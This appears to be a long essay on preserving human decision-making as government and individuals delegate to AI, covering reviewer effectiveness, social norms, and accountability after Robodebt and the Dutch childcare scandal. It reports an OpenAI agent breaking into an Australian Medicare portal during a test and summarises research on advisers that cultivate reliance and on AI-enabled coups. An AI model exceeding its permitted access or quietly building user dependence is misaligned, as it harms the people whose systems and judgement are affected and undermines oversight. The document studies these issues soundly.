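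A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Confirmation bias*, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the first, 192 participants answered hard questions after learning that the model was usually right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped them when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In the second, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

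They then reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that its participants had probably succeeded because they had information the model lacked. GPT-4 is now far behind the best systems, so its scores are out of date. But if reviewers help mainly by supplying information the software lacks, they will have less to add as the software's knowledge improves.

### What effective review needs

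The best-supported condition for useful review is probably that the reviewer has relevant information the software lacks. In a benefits office, for example, she might speak to the claimant. If she sees only the form and the software's recommendation, she can check the recommendation only against her own reading of the same form.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, and considers it promising but in need of more testing. Recording the first judgement also lets an office count how often the software changes a reviewer's mind. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants classified medical images, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Judged by the original labels, they changed 184 decisions from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong.

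When the researchers used an independent radiologist standard and only the 27 unambiguous images, those numbers became 61 and 40. The AI still helped, but much less than the original labels suggested. An office that tests its reviewers against its own old decisions could similarly overestimate how much AI helps. The study doesn't show that judging first makes people more accurate, because everyone who saw the AI's answer had already recorded their own.

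Judging a file before seeing the software's output takes caseworkers about as long as deciding without software, so the county would lose most of the savings if it required this for every file. Requiring it for a few files a week would be feasible and would keep caseworkers in practice.

Giving people more time does not reliably make them more independent of the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, notes that some studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found they relied on it less. In the emissions trial, participants who took longer caught more errors once the analysis allowed for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures. Extra time probably helps most when people can use it to look up useful information.

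Reviewers need authority, but the American judges had plenty and often used it badly. The Colorado social workers also had useful information and colleagues to argue with, in addition to authority. Their teams had to decide unanimously, which may have stopped some poor overrides, although the trial didn't compare teams with people working alone.

Reviewing only selected files is attractive mainly because it can produce a larger net gain with less work. Suppose the county's software can flag 10,000 doubtful files that contain half of its 5,000 errors. Reviewers with the same catch and overturn rates would fix 500 errors and wrongly overturn 75 correct decisions, a net gain of 425. That is more than eight times the gain from reviewing everything, from a tenth as many files. Reviewers could also spend much longer on each file and would probably catch more errors.

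This works only if the software reliably flags the files it might get wrong. If it misreads a rule with high confidence, none of the affected files will reach a reviewer. The county would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged files, and perhaps every refusal, because a wrongful refusal does the most harm. The Colorado results give some indirect support for concentrating on hard cases, since the benefits were largest for the more complex referrals. I doubt that flagging the same share of files would suit every agency.

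Finally, an office could add some deliberately wrong recommendations to a caseworker's queue and correct any she missed before a letter went out. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If the caseworker caught 20 of 100 planted errors, the office could estimate that she catches roughly 20% of real ones, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot.

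For now, there is a stronger case for using planted errors to measure review than to improve it by keeping reviewers alert. In the emissions trial, participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. Telling reviewers what they had missed might work better.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green would change who has to prove what, in two stages, so that an agency could no longer use a system just because a person signs off its decisions. He would still allow human review and government algorithms.

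In the first stage, the agency would have to justify the system in writing. It would show that the system is not for a use that should be banned outright, which Green thinks is true of police facial recognition. It would then assess how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far the algorithm can be trusted, based on tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, while software can do most of the work if the algorithm is reliable and the decision mostly follows fixed rules. In mixed cases, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that adding the algorithm helps.

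The agency would also have to show that its reviewers could do the job. It might test the arrangement first with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use it. After adoption, it would keep monitoring the reviewers, for instance by checking whether their overrides favoured one racial group.

In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency could use the system. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. National agencies could use the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how it responded to them.

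This would deal with the Detroit problem better than any rule about detectives, because Green's first stage is to decide whether the department should use the system at all. The break-even rule alone could make that system look like an excellent case for human review, because it made so many errors. But reviewers who caught 20% of them would still leave most of its matches wrong.

Requiring proof also has a drawback, because existing human decisions may be bad. In Colorado, children whose families had no score had more injuries. Waiting years for approval could do harm, so the scheme would need to allow careful trials. A small county might struggle to run the experiments, and councillors might not understand the results. An approval could soon be out of date if the supplier kept changing the software.

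Green's approach also protects a different kind of human influence than a human-in-the-loop law does. It gives elected representatives control over which systems an agency uses, but it doesn't keep the agency dependent on trained caseworkers. As software improves, more decisions will fall into the category he would mostly automate. A council could approve each proposal for good reasons and later find that the county no longer employed anyone who could do the work.

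## Norms that keep decisions with people

A council that votes on one AI system at a time may never vote on whether the county should keep people who can do the work themselves. Caseworkers, claimants and journalists could still object whenever an office handed an AI system a decision they thought a person should make. If managers expected those objections, they might keep the decision with a person even though no law required it. A social norm like this needs no inspectors and can cover cases that legislators never thought of, but it can also disappear without anyone repealing it.

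### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. The full definition is in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm for a certain kind of situation if enough people in a group meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to the situation.
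2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that the others might reward or punish them.

This preference depends on other people, which separates a norm from a habit, a personal taste or a moral conviction. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does. A man who would never let a chatbot write his wedding speech, even if every other groom did, is following his own conviction. Officials enforce laws with formal penalties, whereas people enforce norms through gossip, criticism or shunning, and sometimes not at all.

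Bicchieri also distinguishes norms from conventions, such as driving on the right. Nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else is on the right, but following a norm usually means giving something up. Suppose two caseworkers can each study a file before looking at the software's answer, or just approve that answer. With the payoffs from Bicchieri's example, each gets 3 if both study their files and 1 if both just approve, perhaps because managers then cut the time allowed for every file. If only one studies her files, she falls behind and gets 0, while her faster colleague gets 4.

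Approving gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two people who care only about these payoffs will both approve and each get 1. A caseworker who accepts a norm of studying the file prefers to study it as long as she expects her colleague to do the same. Two such caseworkers can keep studying their files indefinitely. But if each comes to believe the other has stopped, both will stop, even though neither has changed her mind about how the office should work.

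### Three candidate norms

Three norms might help to keep decisions with people.

1. When an institution decides whether to imprison someone, take a child from its parents or kill in war, a person with the power to decide otherwise must consider the case and make the decision.
2. People should form a view of their own before they ask an AI system about a question that depends on their values or on a judgement they are responsible for.
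3. A leader who has to justify a decision must give reasons that she will defend as her own. "The AI advised it" is not a reason and does not reduce her share of the blame.

The first norm resembles a human-in-the-loop law, and a society could add to the list or shorten it. The second would not apply to looking up a train time. The third lets a leader use AI as much as she likes, as long as she can defend the result without it.

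There is a theoretical argument for the second norm in a model of advice by Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. His model has an AI system that can only talk and a person who is always free to ignore it. He writes ε for the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with every exchange:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly an exchange builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η stays at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, ε settles at η / (η + δ), or about 67%. If having users form a view first halved η and doubled δ, ε would settle at about 33%. Nobody has measured these quantities in real users, so the figures only illustrate how a modest change in each exchange could matter in the long run.

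Oberman measures a person's remaining power by what they could still achieve through choices that don't depend on the advice. The second norm would keep people in practice at making such choices. He also shows that an adviser rewarded for approval in each exchange can do best by building up reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. This can happen without the person noticing. Someone who stops checking an assistant's driving directions because they are usually right may find a year later that he can't work out the route himself.

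### How norms start and collapse

Since people follow a norm partly because others do, a few early changes can spread. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

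Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first man still breaks the window, but nobody will join after seeing only one rioter, so he riots alone. If r is the share of people rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which happens at 1% in the second crowd.

The same arithmetic applies to caseworkers who will let software decide their cases once enough colleagues do. One office could abandon the norm of human decision-making while another, whose staff hold nearly the same opinions, keeps it. Granovetter warned that nobody can safely infer what people want from what the group ends up doing, so even in an office that delegates every decision, many of the staff may prefer to decide cases themselves.

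Real people don't have such exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a little randomness in each person's choice. In one version, somebody with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45% chance of joining at each step, so being one person short of the threshold hardly matters. The randomness made outcomes more predictable. It could also set off a cascade in a group with no willing instigator, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. These are simulations, but they suggest that a large organisation shouldn't assume that nobody will be the first to break a norm, for example by approving a stack of files unread on a busy day.

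People can also be wrong about what others think. *The Rules We Live By* reports that in the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed in one Oregon study was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Mistakes like this can keep a norm in place after most people have stopped believing in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that some norms last despite being "widely unpopular". Such mistakes can also stop a norm from forming. If most caseworkers dislike approving files unread but each thinks her colleagues don't mind, an anonymous staff survey might do more to change this than a new rule would.

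Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority must be to replace an established practice. Online participants worked in changing pairs and earned money when both partners typed the same name for a face in a photograph. After a group settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to insist on a different one. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 participants. Minorities smaller than 25% failed, but once the minority reached 25%, the rest of the group quickly adopted the new name.

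A campaign just below the threshold may see so little progress that it gives up. Centola says in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24% would have little effect and couldn't know how close it was.

The 25% figure probably doesn't carry over to norms about AI. Participants in the experiment were agreeing on a name for a face, and they lost nothing by switching names as long as their partners switched too. A norm against delegation takes up people's time every day, so establishing it may require more than a quarter of the group, and ending it may require less. Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting. The minority in their experiment also never wavered, which few human campaigners can manage but automated accounts could.

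### Nuclear weapons and gene-edited babies

Norms have helped to hold back at least two technologies with obvious uses. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have since fought, and sometimes lost to, enemies that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald compares American decisions in four wars and argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this restraint. In 1945, officials treated the atomic bomb as a legitimate weapon. By 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was complaining about a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, which he wanted to break down. The United States later fought in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and by the Gulf War of 1991 its leaders hardly considered using them.

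Other explanations are possible. North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed or powerful allies, and there were often few suitable targets. The public's aversion may also be weaker than the record implies. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred nuclear weapons when conventional ones would work equally well, but about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed. Many people who seemed to object on principle were judging how well the weapon would work.

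Heritable gene editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change can pass to later generations. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called its clinical use irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to do something similar. Other scientists and Russian health officials objected, and there is no public evidence that he went ahead.

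Laws, as well as norms, have discouraged scientists from starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it (Baylis et al., 2020). But the norm failed when several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans and none exposed them. His work became public partly because he wanted recognition.

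A breach of either norm is hard to hide forever, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and a DNA test can reveal an edit. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and few laboratories have been both able and willing to edit embryos for a pregnancy. The rules are easy to state, since a single explosion or pregnancy counts as a breach. Obeying them has also required fairly little sacrifice, since armies have other weapons and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

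Everyday delegation has almost none of these features. It is hard to detect, because a caseworker who has thought for ten minutes sends the same letter as one who has clicked without reading. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and some have paused work voluntarily, whereas ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. There is no obvious point at which taking advice becomes handing over the decision, and delegating saves time immediately.

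People can also avoid a norm without openly breaking it. Bicchieri recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving people in East Africa who had to repay help and share food. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help, and hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone on the way home. An office that accepted the first candidate norm could similarly record a refusal as an "automatic closure", so that officially nobody had decided anything.

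### Which of the three could hold

The norm for leaders is the most likely to hold, because there are few leaders and their rivals gain by exposing a breach. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Newspapers mocked him, and the AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Companies have met similar resistance. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about refunds, the airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

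Kristersson had only said that he consulted chatbots, which the third norm allows. If leaders are ridiculed as much for admitting this as for letting a chatbot decide, they will learn not to mention it, and voters will know less about where their leaders get advice. Critics would do better to ask leaders for their reasons than to ask whether they used AI.

A norm that reserves certain decisions for people would depend more on law and record-keeping. If every order to take a child into care named the person who made it and stated her reasons, colleagues and journalists would have something to check. They could not tell whether she had really thought about the case, but they could question her about it.

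Forming a view before consulting an AI system is the hardest of these norms to enforce because it happens in private. *The Rules We Live By* suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees the breaches, but may collapse quickly once people learn how common they are. A newspaper report that most doctors asked an AI system before thinking about a diagnosis might end the norm among the doctors who still followed it. Schools, hospitals and courts could make the behaviour visible by asking for a short written view before anyone opens the software, as some experiments with reviewers have done.

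### Jobs people think machines should not do

The first norm would be easier to establish if people already thought some work should stay human whatever machines could do. Simon Friis and James Riley looked for such beliefs in *Performance or Principle* (2025), a survey of 2,357 Americans who each rated ten of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating about 30% of the occupations with AI as it was then. That share rose to 58% when the researchers described an AI that did the work better and more cheaply than people.

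For about 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, respondents thought that replacing people would be morally wrong however good the AI became. Most of the other opposition seems to have been about performance, as with much of the aversion to nuclear weapons in the laboratory experiment, so this opposition could fade as AI improves.

Most of the protected jobs also don't give people leverage over institutions. A government could leave every priest and therapist in place and still run its tax offices, benefits offices and much of its army without people. A norm based on these feelings would protect care and comfort, which matter, but would do little to keep the state dependent on its citizens.

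The survey recorded people's own moral views, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires people to believe that others share those views and will act on them. The Oregon landlords show how badly people can misjudge that. Opinion polls on regulating AI have the same limitation. It is also easier to say in a survey that using a machine therapist is morally wrong than to refuse one when a human therapist costs ten times as much.

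### What users ask a chatbot to decide

*Who's in Charge?*, a study published in January 2026, used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors, worked on it with two researchers at Anthropic. The models rated the conversations for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to reflect the user's values. The norm of forming a view first is meant to prevent something close to the second and third risks.

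Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Users who let Claude make moral judgements had nearly always asked for them, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. Other users asked Claude to write complete messages to partners and relatives. Some sent these word for word and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

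Most of these ratings measure a risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never say so. The ratings are also approximate. On a test set, more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

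In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. But ratings stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

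The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk also grew over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether newer Claude models, more trusting users or a change in who left ratings caused this. Their figures cover only one company's chatbot. They also treat each conversation separately, so they would miss someone who asked the chatbot to make a small decision every day.

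*Who's in Charge?* treats deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. It notes that children rightly defer to their parents. A frightened patient may likewise be right to defer to an AI with more medical knowledge than she has. But the ratings suggest that users won't create the second norm just by rewarding chatbots that follow it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has no colleague looking on. The chatbot could first ask what she thinks, but a company that trains it on immediate approval has little reason to make it ask. When the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it neither discouraged answers that took over the user's judgement nor strongly favoured them.

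### When AI shapes the culture that norms come from

People learn what others expect of them from conversation, news, fiction and gossip, and AI systems now produce or select a growing share of all four. A society might therefore lose its norms about AI partly through AI's influence. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this kind of loss "self-concealing". People notice when they lose a job, but culture shapes what they want, so a change in culture may feel like a change of mind. A generation that grew up asking chatbots for moral advice might find the second norm outdated.

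Sahoo's claim is hard to test, because people who had lost something without realising it would give the same answers as people who had lost nothing. He proposes an index that would track, among other things, how much widely consumed culture people make and how much of its distribution they control. The index would measure how far AI had spread through culture, but not whether anyone was worse off. The Claude users who regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them are some evidence that people can notice a loss, at least when the harm is quick and personal.

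Tom Davidson doubts that AI would take over culture if people kept their wealth. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people with money would still decide what succeeds. He also expects culture to correct itself, because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

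Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as independent of culture, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have very little money but influence right-wing political discussion in the United States and even, he says, Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replied that people would still control this influence because they would own the AI systems that produced culture. He added that ideas that made someone like Musk less effective would also tend to reduce his power, which would limit the spread of those ideas.

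Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful for a different reason. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. With AI, both sides of a debate could easily produce witty writing. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the AI-written material, it might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose the side they found more convincing. This assumes that people would see both sides, which would depend on whoever controlled the recommendations.

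Davidson's reply is weaker if wages disappear and a few people own most of the wealth, as he expects. Those few would then have most of the influence over culture, and they might not want norms that limit what they can delegate. His account of how culture corrects itself also works better for some harms than for others. It works when someone spends all day with a flattering chatbot and loses his job, because his friends see that as a warning. But when a manager lets AI make her decisions and wins a promotion, her colleagues will copy her for the reason Davidson gives.

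## How courts, parliaments and elections correct automated government

When a government agency hands decisions to software and the software gets them wrong, the people harmed have to look to courts, parliaments and elections. These have corrected several such failures, so there is a record of how long correction takes and who has to push for it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. But a forum can't question anyone about a harm nobody has noticed, and its judgement does little good if nothing changes afterwards. This section therefore treats accountability as four steps, all of which automation affects: noticing the harm, explaining the conduct, judging it and correcting what went wrong.

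1. **Someone notices the harm.** Software repeats the same mistake in every similar case, so the pattern is easy to find for anyone who can see all the files. A claimant sees only her own letter, though, and the caseworkers who used to see hundreds may have gone.
2. **Someone has to answer for it.** A minister can blame the department, the department can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the way the department used its product.
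3. **A body with the power to do so orders a change.** Courts generally need a person with a case. An agency that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions can afford to give in on any one of them and keep the rule.
4. **The change happens.** An agency can switch software off in an afternoon. Repairing the old decisions takes years and needs staff who understand them.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government looked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from the tax office and spreading it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings for the next 13 fortnights. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system counted A$13,000 as earned while she was on benefits. Unless she could explain the difference,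 perhaps with payslips several years old, the government claimed she owed a debt.

Staff had usually checked such discrepancies with the employer. The new scheme left that work to the claimant, so the department could send about as many letters in a week as it had once handled in a year.

The government had been warned before the scheme started. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, legal advice in November 2014 found that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

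APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The harm was therefore visible within eighteen months, but the later steps in correcting it took much longer. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department could accept each defeat without appealing and keep using the method on everyone else.

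It tried something similar in court. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, and the department dropped the debt, leaving the court little to decide. The department also dropped the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, and her lawyers kept the case going by claiming interest on the money. On 19 November 2019, with the case approaching, the government announced that it would stop raising debts by averaging alone. Eight days later it conceded, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

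By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a A$112 million class action settlement on top of refunds. Claimants with free lawyers forced the correction, five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry. The judge in the class action thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm hadn't agreed to be paid only if it won.

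Elections did more to bring about an inquiry into Robodebt than to stop the scheme. Voters returned the government in May 2019, almost four years after Robodebt began. Labor then promised a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the commission a key election commitment. The commission began after Labor won in 2022 and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to The New Daily (2023). The commissioner's preface, printed in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

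The inquiry also led to more compensation for the victims. In 2021 the judge had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up". The commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 the court set aside the old settlement and approved up to A$548.5 million more. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, expects the last individually assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, more than thirteen years after the government's own lawyers objected to the scheme.

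The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding. He was prime minister from August 2018 until the 2022 election, so one of the people with the most to answer for led the government for much of the time when someone should have been held accountable for Robodebt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

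The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. For years, if parents couldn't show they had paid their own share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. A small gap in the paperwork could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

Software played a smaller part in this than in Robodebt. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion. An official then reviewed each high-scoring application without being told why it scored high. But the authority also pursued all the customers of childminding agencies it suspected of fraud, and people rather than software applied the repayment rule.

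In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped childcare benefit payments to parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained repeatedly. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, which the authority didn't pay. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own legal advisers, had reached much the same conclusion in a memo that March. Her superiors set it aside, and the public didn't learn of the memo until 2020.

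Parents who sued usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had accepted that the law required full repayment. It reversed that position in October 2019, about five years after the Eindhoven complaints began. By then two journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had been publishing leaked documents, and a few members of parliament had been asking the same questions for many months. One of the most persistent, Pieter Omtzigt, belonged to a party in the governing coalition.

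*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the law. The government offered each affected parent €30,000 and resigned on 15 January 2021. Early estimates were of around 26,000 affected parents, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

The resignation had limited consequences for the ministers, because an election was due two months later and they stayed on as caretakers. Mark Rutte's party came first again, and he led the next government too. Voters had access to the facts, but they were also choosing between parties on the pandemic, housing and other issues.

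In both countries, the first people to object knew individual cases or the text of the law well, but their objections had little effect until someone outside the government could use them. Neither country had an institution that reliably moved a complaint from the first step to the third. The Dutch parents depended on one stubborn lawyer, while the Australians depended on a claim for interest that the government had not paid.

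### The Medicare portal

In a more recent Australian case, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. It was researching medical spending as part of an internal test in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages.

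| Who learned of the breach | Date in 2026 | Days after it happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | 54 |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by email | 10 September | 83 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 19 September | 92 |
| The public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks after August "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It then wrote to a public tip-off inbox, and staff found the message the next afternoon. The government also had delays. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing unless both sides consented. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the prime minister later announced the breach at a press conference in New York.

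A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. That was the most worrying admission of the hearing, because it means that discovering the breach depended on the company that had caused it. OpenAI's practice has improved since. Kwon said the company had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

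The government acted quickly once the public knew. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents promptly or refusing independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the government has kept the full review secret and won't introduce its legislation until 2027. Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. So the committee has made the company answer in public, but the binding changes are still only planned. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported that a Senate committee had already recommended an AI law in 2024.

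Ministers took less than seven weeks to respond to a breach whose direct effects they called minor, whereas Robodebt had wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people for years. One likely reason is that a foreign company, OpenAI, was at fault for the breach. The government had little to lose by investigating OpenAI, but investigating Robodebt would have meant investigating its own ministers and giving up the savings.

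### Officials who question or refuse orders

The people who have to carry out a bad policy may object before a court or parliament hears about it. They can ask for the instruction in writing, work slowly, leak a document or refuse. The 2014 Australian legal advice and the Dutch legal memo didn't stop the policies at the time, but years later they helped to show what the departments had known.

Automation can remove this check without anyone overruling an official. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers took over routine decisions at the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. Discretion passed from caseworkers to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code.

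The number of people involved matters as well as their positions, because a government that needs fewer accomplices can keep a secret more easily. Suppose an unlawful order needs 500 people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If software does most of the work and only five people are involved, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures would differ, and one report may achieve nothing.

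The same applies to the use of force. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had entered the chamber and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said parliament had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. If the soldiers and police had been machines that followed orders, they would have cleared the building.

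*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people and that advanced AI could end that requirement. One proposed defence is to keep people in enforcement posts. A law might allow only human officers to arrest someone, evict a family, seize property or use force against a crowd, whatever software did in the background.

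To be useful, the law would have to set a minimum number of officers. One officer approving the actions of a thousand drones would satisfy a rule about human involvement, but a ruler could easily choose one who was loyal. Like the county's caseworkers, the officers would need protection when they refused an unlawful order, and their careers couldn't depend entirely on the person giving it. Even then, a ruler can keep looking until someone agrees. In October 1973, the American attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him. The refusals still mattered because they alarmed Congress and the public, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

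Many human enforcers abuse their power, and people who live with a corrupt or violent police force might reasonably prefer a machine that follows the rules. Designers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and probably should. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusals from every copy at once, far faster than anyone could change which orders an army of human soldiers is willing to follow.

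### When the watchdogs change sides

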